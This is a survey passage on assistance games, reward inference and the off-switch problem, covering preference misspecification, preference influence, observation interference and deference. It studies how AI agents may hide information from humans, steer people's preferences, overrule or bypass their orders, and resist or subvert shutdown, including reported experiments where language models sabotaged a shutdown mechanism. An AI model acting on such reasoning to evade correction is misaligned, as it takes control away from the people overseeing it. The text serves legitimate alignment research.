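The agent books the flight at either belief, but the error affects whether it asks again first. At a belief of 0.84, one or two more questions were worthwhile at 0.1 points each. At 0.998, the agent expects to lose only 0.01 points by booking immediately, so it stops asking. The same error makes it too willing to ask the first question, which it values at 2.4 points instead of 1.0.

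If a second answer arrives anyway, the agent may book the wrong trip. After one "flight" and one "train", the correct belief is 0.57, which favours the flight. Assuming $\beta=1$, the agent ends at 0.36 and books the train. It treats both answers as near-certain, so its choice depends on a tiny difference between the probabilities of two very unlikely mistakes.

One safeguard is for the agent to allow for its model being wrong. Suppose it reserves a probability of 0.1 for the possibility that her answers carry no information about her type. The contradictory pair is so unlikely for either type at $\beta=1$ that this probability jumps to 0.95. Under that hypothesis the odds on her type are still 60:40, so the agent's overall belief in the time type is 0.59 and it books the flight, as it should. However, the agent learns more slowly from people who do answer reliably. One "flight" now raises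 the belief to 0.96 instead of 0.998. The agent also needs another way to find out what she wants, because the extra hypothesis gives it no information about that. The safeguard works only when her answers fit neither type well. If she makes the same mistake every time, they will fit one of the types, possibly the wrong one.

### Preferences or mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an agent could infer both a person's preferences and her systematic mistakes from her behaviour alone. They describe her by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all her biases. The agent knows her policy $\pi$ perfectly but must still consider every pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R)=\pi$.

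Such a pair exists for every reward function, because one possible planner outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. A traveller who always flies may prefer flying and choose well, prefer trains and choose as badly as possible, or have no preference and fly out of habit. All three accounts predict the same bookings in every situation, so watching her for longer can't show which one is correct.

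The Boltzmann formula has this problem too. It depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so reversing the sign of both changes no probability. The agent treats the answer "flight" as evidence that the person prefers the flight only because its designer assumed that $\beta$ is positive.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, without such an assumption, every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function compatible with the evidence.

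A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any pair that explains the behaviour contains enough information to compute $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything;
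- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does;
- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

The pair that people would recognise as correct is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it with examples. In one, an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of the participants would have to include such details.

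The result about opposites is more damaging, and it doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any pair $(p,R)$, the agent can flip the reward function and have the planner flip it back. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and is almost as simple, so simplicity cannot distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite. (Both results assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short to write.)

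To break the tie, the agent needs an assumption that doesn't come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern which preferences are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody has made a mistake. One candidate is that the planner is close to noisily rational. Another is that the agent knows the reward function in some tasks and can learn the planner from those.

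A third approach is to look at how she reaches a decision. In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money, or she may want to lose because she is attracted to him. She is after the money if she reasoned from the cards, which favour her, and hoping to lose if she reasoned from Bob's confidence, which suggests that he has the better hand. This works only if the observer can tell what each step of her reasoning refers to, which is hard in a computer program and much harder in a brain.

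Asking her still requires an assumption, because saying "I prefer the train" is also behaviour. The agent has to assume that people's statements about their preferences are usually true. Most people would accept this mild assumption, but the agent couldn't have learned it from her bookings.

Learning the response model from data also requires some prior knowledge of what the person wants. To estimate the traveller's $\beta$, the agent could offer her the same seat at two prices and count how often she picks the more expensive one. These questions take up her time without revealing her type, and they work only if she prefers to pay less. Laidlaw and colleagues could learn their human models from recordings because they knew which blueprint each person was building. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites a 2019 attempt to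 learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks, which found this difficult without prior knowledge.

### How far a small error can spread

No response model will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared agents that knew which bias a simulated human had with agents that always assumed she was Boltzmann-rational. In random decision problems and a driving task, the wrong assumption did far more harm than the biases. In one example, a short-sighted human walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. An agent that assumes she considered both will conclude the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the farther one, or more.

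Hong and colleagues proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The discouraging one applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering. However close the assumed model is to the human's real behaviour, the squared error in the estimated $\theta$ can exceed half its largest possible value. The proof constructs a human for whom this happens by changing her behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. The model is then almost right about every action except the ones the agent observes. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, which seems fair.

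The encouraging theorem gives a bound. Let $\pi_H$ be the human's real policy, $\hat\pi_H$ the agent's model of it, and $\hat\theta$ the value of $\theta$ that best fits the data. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi_H\,\|\,\hat\pi_H)\big]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the human visits. Halving the error in the model halves the bound on the error in the reward function. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that making an option more rewarding never makes her less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it. They also assume that only one value of $\theta$ fits the data best.

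For a human who is more short-sighted than the agent assumes, they bound the divergence in turn. If she discounts later rewards by $\gamma$ per step and the agent assumes $\hat\gamma$,

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi_H\,\|\,\hat\pi_H)\big]\le\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)(1-\gamma)}\,|\hat\gamma-\gamma|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, $\hat\gamma=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.8$, the right-hand side is 50. The divergence in such a problem can't exceed about 22 anyway, so here the bound rules nothing out. It supports the claim that small errors have small effects, but only for errors much smaller than this one.

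The experiments are more reassuring, because in every case a small error in the model of the human went with a small error in the estimated reward. In grid mazes, simulated humans either undervalued later rewards or overestimated their control over where they would move. In a game called Lunar Lander, where the unknown $\theta$ was the position of the landing pad, they misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning to fly.

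Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human. They then moved the agent's model of the human in steps from near-perfect play towards this policy, and the estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily. This is the best evidence here that better human models lead to better reward estimates, but it is limited because the "human" was an average of ten people, the agent had only one number to learn, and each step moved the model directly towards the correct one.

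Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, required the estimated reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the true one. They proved that an agent that assumes Boltzmann-rationality can then tolerate a wrong value of the rationality parameter $\beta$, but no other error in its model of the human. If the estimate only has to yield the right *best* policy, the agent can tolerate any human who takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the best one most often.

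The theorem that a wrong $\beta$ is harmless assumes unlimited data, so the traveller example doesn't contradict it. With enough answers, the agent would identify the traveller's type at either value of $\beta$. But a wrong $\beta$ can still matter in the long run if the agent also has to learn the size of the rewards. Assuming $\beta=1$ instead of 0.2 then makes it estimate her 7-point preference for the flight as 1.4 points. It still ranks the options correctly, but it judges that a question that takes away half a point is clearly not worth asking.

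A nearly correct discount rate doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in 2022. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in reverse. With any error in the agent's discount rate, however small, the distance between the true reward function and the estimate can be 0.5 or more. The same holds if the agent is slightly wrong about how actions change the world. This is because very different reward functions can lead a person with a given discount rate to behave identically. These reward functions all rank policies the same way at exactly her rate, so an agent using that rate could pick any of them, but their rankings differ at a slightly different rate.

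They also proved that, for any continuous model of behaviour, an arbitrarily small change in the human's policy can reverse the estimated ranking. This result is less serious than it sounds, because the distance used to measure the error ignores how strong the preferences are. Someone who slightly prefers the flight and someone who slightly prefers the train behave almost identically but rank the trips in opposite order, and mistaking one for the other does either of them almost no harm.

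Skalse and Abate criticise the bound by Hong and colleagues because several reward functions usually fit the data equally well and because two functions with nearly equal parameters can rank policies in opposite order. Both points are correct, but Skalse and Abate mostly consider every possible reward function, whereas Hong and colleagues' agents had to learn a single number. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in the earlier paper that some of the negative results disappear when the agent considers a narrow enough family of reward functions. An agent that weighs only fare, hours and changes of train is therefore probably less sensitive to a wrong response model, but it can't learn anything else the traveller cares about.

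### Preferences that change

An assistance game fixes $\theta$ before the first move. Real preferences change, and sometimes asking about them helps to form them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the order of the questions affected what people reported about their own values. In another study, some participants changed their minds after the researchers argued for one of the answers. An agent that asks about the flight first may therefore get a different answer from one that asks about the train first, and both will treat the answer as evidence of a preference that existed before they asked.

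If the traveller can answer "I don't know", she doesn't have to make up a preference on the spot. But the agent may use up a question and learn little, and its response model has to cover the new answer. The "about equal" option that Bıyık, Losey and colleagues tested in simulation is similar, but in their model that answer means two options are close in value. The flight and the train aren't close in value for either type, so if the traveller can't choose, it's more likely that neither type describes her or that she hasn't decided yet.

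An agent can also change preferences through what it does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting $\theta$ change along with the state of the world:

$$P(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$$

The agent's action $a$ can then affect both what happens and how the human judges it. The difficulty is deciding which $\theta$ should count.

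In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He dislikes them at first, so seeing one is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer who values each further one at +100. Suppose the agent shows him one at each of ten steps. If each step is scored by what Bob wants at that moment, the agent collects −100 once and +100 nine times, a total of 800. By his original preferences, the total is −1,000. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning implicitly maximise the first total, because each click reflects what the person wants when clicking.

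Using only the original preferences creates the opposite problem. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the agent learns what he wants, the agent will keep showing them to him and do nothing to help him change. The same could happen to someone who already endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when they start using a therapy chatbot.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what the agent should optimise when preferences change. Each definition either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the agent could only do nothing. Planning less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people but can create others. We also can't tell from the payoffs alone which influence is acceptable. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with physiotherapy exercises that Bob hates at first and later values, the payoffs would be the same, but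 many people would welcome the change. These examples are constructed and involve no participants, so they show which incentives an objective creates but not how strongly real systems respond to them.

Uncertainty about $\theta$, which is supposed to make an agent careful, doesn't remove the incentive. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent that can override what a human wants. To put invented numbers on their argument, suppose that leaving her alone is worth 10. Replacing her wishes with ones that are easy to satisfy gives a result worth 9.8 by her original reward function, and 20 by one that counts the new wishes. If the agent gives the second function a probability of only 5%, overriding her is worth

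$$0.95\times9.8+0.05\times20\approx10.3$$

so the agent gains by doing it. Ruling out the second function entirely would prevent this, but the agent would then give no weight to changes of mind that she would be glad of.

### What the human doesn't see

In the original CIRL game, both players see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and examines whether an agent that shares the human's goals would ever hide information from her. In the paper, an action interferes with her observations if another action has the same effects on the world and the reward but would tell her strictly more. The paper identifies three reasons for an optimal agent to interfere.

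One reason for an agent to hide information from the human is to send a message. If the agent has learned of a rail strike and has no other way to tell the traveller, it can blank out the train timetable. This can be the agent's best action even when the human plays perfectly. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an equally good pair of policies in which the agent's policy as a whole hides nothing, but those policies may require the two players to communicate through a code that no real person would think of using.

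The agent may also hide information to find out what she wants. Suppose a special offer makes the flight faster and cheaper than the train. Both types would take the flight, so the agent would learn nothing from her choice. If the agent hides the offer, the cost type will probably take the train, and the agent can use what it learns for her next ten trips. The agent has this incentive when the human simply picks what looks best at the moment. The incentive disappears if she plays the game optimally or has a channel for telling the agent her preferences, which is a good argument for giving her such a channel.

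The last reason comes from the Boltzmann model itself. Suppose the traveller makes her own booking with $\beta=1$, and the flight is better than the train by 9 points in clear weather and by 1 point in fog, with both equally likely. If she sees the forecast, she picks the train on 27% of foggy days and loses 0.14 points on average over all days. If she doesn't see it, she compares the trips on their average difference of 5 points, almost always flies, and loses only 0.03. An agent that relies on this model will withhold the forecast. But a person who knows that the flight is better in any weather might never choose the train, and withholding the forecast would then not help her.

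Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this interference "deception" because a human who knows the agent's policy becomes less certain without forming systematically false beliefs. But few people will know the policy of an agent they use. The paper's own evidence is a set of proofs and a computational model. In the model, the agent had a stronger incentive to interfere when it had more private information. The paper also cites experiments showing that training language models on human feedback can teach them to mislead people.

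### Several people with different aims

When an agent serves several people, they no longer all share its objective, and some may gain by misleading it. Suppose an agent books a trip for five colleagues who are travelling together, and it chooses whatever most of them ask for. Two want the flight, two want the train, and the fifth wants the coach. The fifth hates flying, so she gains by asking for the train instead.

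*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies a classic theorem about voting to this situation. Ideally, each person would have one best way to behave, whatever the others do. If people care much less about what they do while teaching than about what the agent does later, a deterministic method can meet this ideal only by limiting the outcome to two possibilities or by letting one person decide.

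They also tested maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with two simulated humans on a small grid. A solver looked for the demonstration that would serve the second human best. She did best by demonstrating what she really wanted when the first human's goals were similar to hers, but when their goals conflicted, she did better by in effect exaggerating, to pull the agent's estimate back towards her own goals.

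Lying becomes less attractive if it has a price. In another of their games, people take turns choosing among several options and receive the reward for each choice immediately. Suppose somebody's favourite is worth $R^*$ to her and her next best option is worth $\Delta$ less. If she has $T$ turns and chooses something other than her favourite in more than a fraction $1-\gamma$ of them ($\gamma$ is no longer a discount here), she loses more than $(1-\gamma)T\Delta$. The agent then acts once, which can gain her at most $R^*$. So lying that often can't pay if

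$$T>\frac{R^*}{(1-\gamma)\Delta}$$

With a favourite worth 0.6, a next best option worth 0.5, and a limit of one lie in ten, each person needs more than 60 turns before the agent acts once. That might suit people who would be operating the machine anyway, but not colleagues planning a trip.

An agent serving one person only needs to learn her favourite option, but an agent serving several people also needs to know how much each of them would lose by getting something else. Fickinger and colleagues prove that an agent that sees only favourites can keep losing welfare in every later round, even if everyone demonstrates honestly and without mistakes.

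In their remedy, the agent chooses whose turn it is. It carries out a person's choice only if she hasn't made that choice before, and occasionally takes a random action instead. This gives her a reason to choose her options in order of preference, so the agent learns her full ranking. With $M$ options, the group is guaranteed at least about $1/\sqrt{M\log M}$ of the best possible total welfare, up to a constant that the bound doesn't specify. For ten options that is roughly a fifth, or possibly less, depending on the constant. The method also relies on people working out that honesty is in their interest, and Fickinger and colleagues did not test it with people.

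## When an uncertain agent stops deferring

A request for approval is also a query, and one of its possible answers is "stop". If an agent always asked before doing anything risky and always accepted that answer, people could limit the damage from a wrong reward function or response model. But an agent that maximises the human's reward may not behave this way. It can't achieve most objectives after it is switched off, so almost any objective gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

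### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. An agent is considering an action worth $U$ to the human, who knows $U$ while the agent has only a belief about it. The agent has three options:

- act immediately, bypassing the human, for a reward of $U$;
- switch itself off, for a reward of 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can either permit it, for $U$, or switch the agent off, for 0.

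If the human permits the action with probability $\pi(U)$, the agent's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

A rational human permits the action only when it is good for her. Waiting for her decision therefore keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones, so $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks $U$ could have either sign. $\Delta$ is again the value of information, in this case the information the agent gets from her decision.

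Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately is worth $0.7\times4-0.3\times6=1.0$ on average. A perfect human would permit the action only when it is worth +4, so waiting for her decision is worth $0.7\times4=2.8$.

Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability $e$. She blocks a good action with that probability and permits a bad one equally often, so waiting is worth

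$$2.8(1-e)-1.8e=2.8-4.6e$$

Waiting is worth more than acting, which is worth 1.0, only if $e$ is below about 0.39. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth 0.5, half as much as acting. The incentive to wait therefore depends on her decision being related to $U$.

As the agent becomes more confident that the action is good, it tolerates fewer errors:

| Probability of +4 | Act immediately | Wait for a perfect human | Highest error rate at which the agent waits |
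|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 3.90 | 3.96 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure it should drive there safely, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

For a belief in the shape of a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they prove that

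$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with $\pi'$, which measures how sharply the human's willingness to permit the action rises with its value. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if corrections, meaning any human decisions that override its best guess, were random.

The game assumes that the agent loses nothing by asking. At 99% confidence, even a perfect human's approval adds only 0.06, so an agent that loses 0.1 by asking will act without her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that with any loss from asking, an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. They conclude that a human who values her role as supervisor should not penalise messages. This conflicts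 with the advice to penalise an agent for its questions, but a designer could resolve the conflict by exempting requests for approval of risky actions.

### Uncertain, but fully updated

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised an objection to this approach that he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to defer only while it expects the human's answer to improve its decision. Once the agent has learned what it can, it may still be uncertain but have no reason to defer.

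Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, so waiting for her is worth 2.34. The agent then finds a test of the action that errs only 5% of the time, independently of her, and relying on the test alone is worth 2.57. If the action passes, the agent's confidence that the action is good rises from 0.70 to 0.98, and the agent would wait only for someone who errs less than about 3% of the time.

Suppose the human says "stop" anyway. The agent updates on her order by Bayes' rule, and its confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.83. The action still has an expected value of 2.3, so the agent goes ahead, despite a 17% chance that she is right. Before the test, the same order would have lowered its confidence to 0.21, and it would have stopped.

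Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their conclusion. In their game, the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about $U$. If the agent had other sources, they write, it might disable its off switch, gather information from them and then decide for itself.

### What obedience costs

Deference can also leave the human worse off when the agent's model is right. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study an agent that receives an order at every step, updates its estimate of $\theta$ and then chooses whether to follow the order. They prove that the best policy is to obey every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the agent can get more reward for her by sometimes disobeying. As its estimate approaches the true $\theta$, it comes to follow only the orders that are the best available actions.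 Less rational humans gain more from the agent's disobedience in the long run, but the agent learns about them more slowly.

These results assume that the agent's reward family contains the human's reward function. Suppose an agent considers only hours and money, and a traveller can choose among trips of two hours for $40, three hours for $60 and four hours for $80. She orders the three-hour trip because it is the only one with step-free access. One of the other two trips is at least as good under any weights the agent puts on hours and money. The agent can therefore always find a reason to overrule her, and it can't learn about step-free access however many times she repeats the order.

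In Milli and colleagues' simulations, agents with missing features were less obedient than they should have been and sometimes did worse than an agent that obeyed blindly. Agents with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than the blindly obedient agent. This suggests that it is better to give an agent too many features than too few.

They also propose a way for an agent to detect that it is missing features. It obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it fits an estimate of $\theta$ to that order alone and checks whether the order would be the best action under that estimate. If the orders often fail this check, the agent's features probably can't explain what the human wants, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. However, the simulated humans were Boltzmann-rational,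 and the check can't detect every kind of error.

### When the mistake is in the agent's own program

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which an agent's error also removes its reason to accept correction. In one case, a human can order a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one agent out of ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the agent calculates the risky action's value as $2+52\theta$. This agent values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human says. It may be uncertain about $\theta$, but no evidence about it could change the agent's choice.

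The human loses 50 in the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and $\theta=1$. This lowers the average by 2.5, while all the other cases together can add at most 1.45. Letting the agent shut down partway through doesn't help, because the faulty agent calculates that continuing is better.

Carey then hard-codes the agent to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working agent takes the safe action and gets a reward of 1. A faulty agent starts the risky action but shuts down before doing any harm, and gets 0. The average reward is 0.9.

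This protection fails if the faulty agent can avoid situations where the command works. A large reward for shutting down makes every agent switch itself off, including the working ones. Another remedy gives the agent as much reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the shutdown button would slightly reduce the agent's reward, but fails if avoiding it would slightly increase that reward, for example by letting the agent use the button's parts for something else.

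Carey also describes an error that Milli and colleagues' check would miss. Suppose the agent's program treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and carries out the bad one whenever it chooses between them. The agent predicts the human's orders perfectly during the obedient period, but afterwards it takes the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the agent will permanently ignore orders to shut down.

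A sign error is an extreme case, and Carey's examples don't indicate how common such errors are. But they show that the theorems about deference rely on the same parts of the program whose failures an off switch is supposed to guard against. The block-building agent in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* had correct code but the wrong response model, and the human sometimes couldn't correct it either.

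### Replies to the objection

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether an agent treating a shutdown order as evidence about its reward is a feature or a bug. Those who consider it a feature can argue that an agent with correct beliefs is right to act on them. In the example with the test, the agent that overrules the human earns more for her on average, and few people would want the car to obey the toddler.

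But the human usually can't tell whether the agent's beliefs are correct. Suppose an agent is 99% confident and the human errs 10% of the time. If the confidence is justified, acting is worth 3.90 and deferring 3.56, so deferring loses 0.34. If the right probability is 70%, acting is worth 1.0 and deferring 2.34, so acting loses 1.34. A designer should therefore prefer deference if there is more than about a one-in-five chance that the agent is overconfident in this way. The agent can't make this judgement for the designer, because its 99% already includes every doubt it has. So the reply is correct about an ideal agent, but it is little help in deciding whether a real agent should defer.

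Another reply is to keep the agent's prior broad, so that it stays uncertain for longer. Milli and colleagues' results on extra features support this, as do simulations in which Benavoli and colleagues gave the agent 30 noisy preferences from each of 1,000 artificial humans. Agents that kept only a single best estimate of the reward function never deferred, while those that kept even a rough approximation of the full belief sometimes did.

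Milli and colleagues found that a single best estimate made an agent more likely to follow the first order it received. The two results differ because one concerns whether to ask and the other whether to follow an order. An agent with a single estimate has no reason to ask, because it treats that estimate as certain. But once it has received an order, an estimate fitted to that order alone will usually favour following it. A designer who wants an agent to ask questions and follow early orders needs one that keeps its uncertainty and gives those orders a lot of weight.

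Broad priors also have limits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that an agent gets the most reward when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthens the incentive to defer but lowers the reward, and it lowers it further when the agent has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between an agent that resists being switched off and one that is too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves open whether designers could use knowledge of human preferences to build priors that favour deferring. A prior that is merely broad still narrows as evidence arrives, so it postpones the problem of fully updated deference. Carey adds that no practical agent can consider every possible reward function, and Carey's faulty agent was wrong about something its prior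 didn't cover.

The remaining reply is to build in deference separately, so that it doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the human's reward. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify, paired with a learning agent that has no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such an agent is feasible but doesn't construct one.

A finite reward bonus for obeying shutdown orders doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey them. If the bonus is 10, an agent that can finish three tasks worth 4 each by ignoring the order will ignore it. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. With an infinite bonus, the agent cannot compare one task with another, because infinity plus 4 equals infinity plus 1. Benavoli and colleagues instead keep two separate numbers, one for compliance and one for the task. The agent compares options by compliance and uses the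 task number only to break ties. Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean because no amount of the lesser good adds up to the greater one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks separate rewards in strict order. It first proves that no single reward function can satisfy five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment where the agent can switch off or rewrite its own rewards.

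This is the most direct answer to the objection, because the ordering doesn't weaken as the agent learns. But in Benavoli and colleagues' model, the human has already given or withheld the order when the agent chooses, so the agent cannot avoid the order beforehand, whereas Carey's agent did so by going round the button. Strict priority is also hard to apply to vaguer rules. An agent that puts "do not kill" above everything might refuse to drive, since any trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues consider "shut down when told" easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, for instance by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

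Stating the priority in words doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. The experiments don't show that the models were weighing the human's error rate against their own confidence.

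### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will never keep running when a vigilant human would have asked it to stop, if four conditions hold, including that the agent knows everything the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, examine what happens when the human and the agent each have private information. In their example, a human wants to delete files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the agent knows whether its deletion code is older or newer. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

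| Reward for running the code | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the human can't tell which code it has. She refuses on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. Across both versions, always waiting is worth 1 on average.

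The human and the agent can do better if the agent runs older code without asking and waits for approval only when it has newer code. The human can then infer from a request that the code is newer, and she approves it only on version 2.0. The average rises to 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The best agent sometimes acts without asking the human, even though she makes no mistakes and it has exactly her objective.

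If the agent could tell her which code it had, she could make the right decision in all four cases, for an average of 2, and the agent could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the agent can communicate everything it has observed. But when the channel is more limited, adding a single message can cause an agent that always waited to almost never wait.

Giving the human more information can also reduce deference. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always waits if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the full number, the best agent runs one kind of code without asking and asks only about the other. When it asks, she can infer which kind it has, and the full number lets her make good use of that. The average reward rises from 1 to 1.33 while deference falls, so a measure that improves one may harm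 the other.

The agent can bypass the human even if she doesn't interpret its requests as signals. In that case, extra information can also lower the reward, which may give the agent a reason to keep her less informed. All these results concern one decision by a rational human whose feedback is free, and Garber and colleagues don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice. They add that bypassing the human could matter even when it maximises the reward, because the reward function may not capture everything she cares about.

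### Conflicts that look like mistakes

In the off-switch game, the agent's estimate of the human's error rate determines whether it defers to her. Benavoli and colleagues argue that the usual way of collecting preferences inflates this estimate. People's values often conflict, and a comparison forces them to choose even when neither option is better overall.

Suppose a traveller choosing between a flight and a train cares about comfort and carbon emissions. The flight is 7 points better than the train on comfort and 6 points worse on emissions. She puts a weight $w$ on comfort and $1-w$ on emissions, and picks the flight when $7w-6(1-w)$ is positive, which requires $w$ above 0.46. The weight varies with her mood, averaging 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She will pick the train about 35% of the time, even though she never misjudges either trip.

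An agent that assumes she has a single reward function will treat those choices as errors. If it assumes she makes errors at the same rate when she approves or stops its actions, it will still defer in the original example, where the limit was 0.39. At a confidence of 0.75, the limit falls to 0.33 and the agent stops deferring to her, even though she has made no mistakes.

The proposed remedy is to let her say that she can't compare the two options, and to have the agent keep several reward functions instead of one. Her preferences are then incomplete, meaning that for some pairs she neither prefers one option nor considers them equal. Adding a $5 voucher to one of two equally good trips would settle the choice, but it wouldn't settle this one. The agent rejects an option only if another is better when it considers all her values together. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the human is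 rational in this wider sense, the agent never rejects deferring to her.

This does not prove that the agent will defer, because acting immediately may also remain an option, and the agent then needs another rule to choose between them. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that it should take no action while the options remain incomparable, but doing nothing may be unsafe. The remedy also doesn't help with real mistakes. An agent that is certain of an error-prone human's values still rejects deferring. Their simulations tested how uncertainty affects deference, but not whether people would use a "can't compare" answer as the model assumes.

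## Clarifying questions from language-model agents in practice

The agents in the off-switch examples hold an explicit belief and calculate whether an answer is worth waiting for, but most language-model agents do neither. Whether a language-model agent asks the traveller a question or books a trip without asking depends largely on what its training rewarded.

### Why training can favour guessing

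Laidlaw and colleagues object that rating single replies discourages a model from asking questions. Suppose the traveller types "Book me something to Edinburgh for Friday". The agent can book a flight immediately, which would suit six travellers in ten, or ask whether she cares more about time or money. In an example with invented scores, annotators who rate each reply by itself might give 1 to a booking that suits them, 0 to one that doesn't, and 0.3 to a question, since it leaves them without a ticket. Booking then scores 0.6 on average and asking scores 0.3, so training makes guessing more likely. If the annotators instead rated the whole conversation and took off 0.1 for the extra exchange, asking would score 0.9, provided she answered accurately.

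Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, give a similar explanation: models learn to produce whatever annotators rate as helpful, and they don't express uncertainty if doing so earns no reward. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, add that ratings tend to reward fluent wording more than the information a question elicits. A model that does ask may therefore use safe, generic questions such as "Could you tell me more?"

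### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

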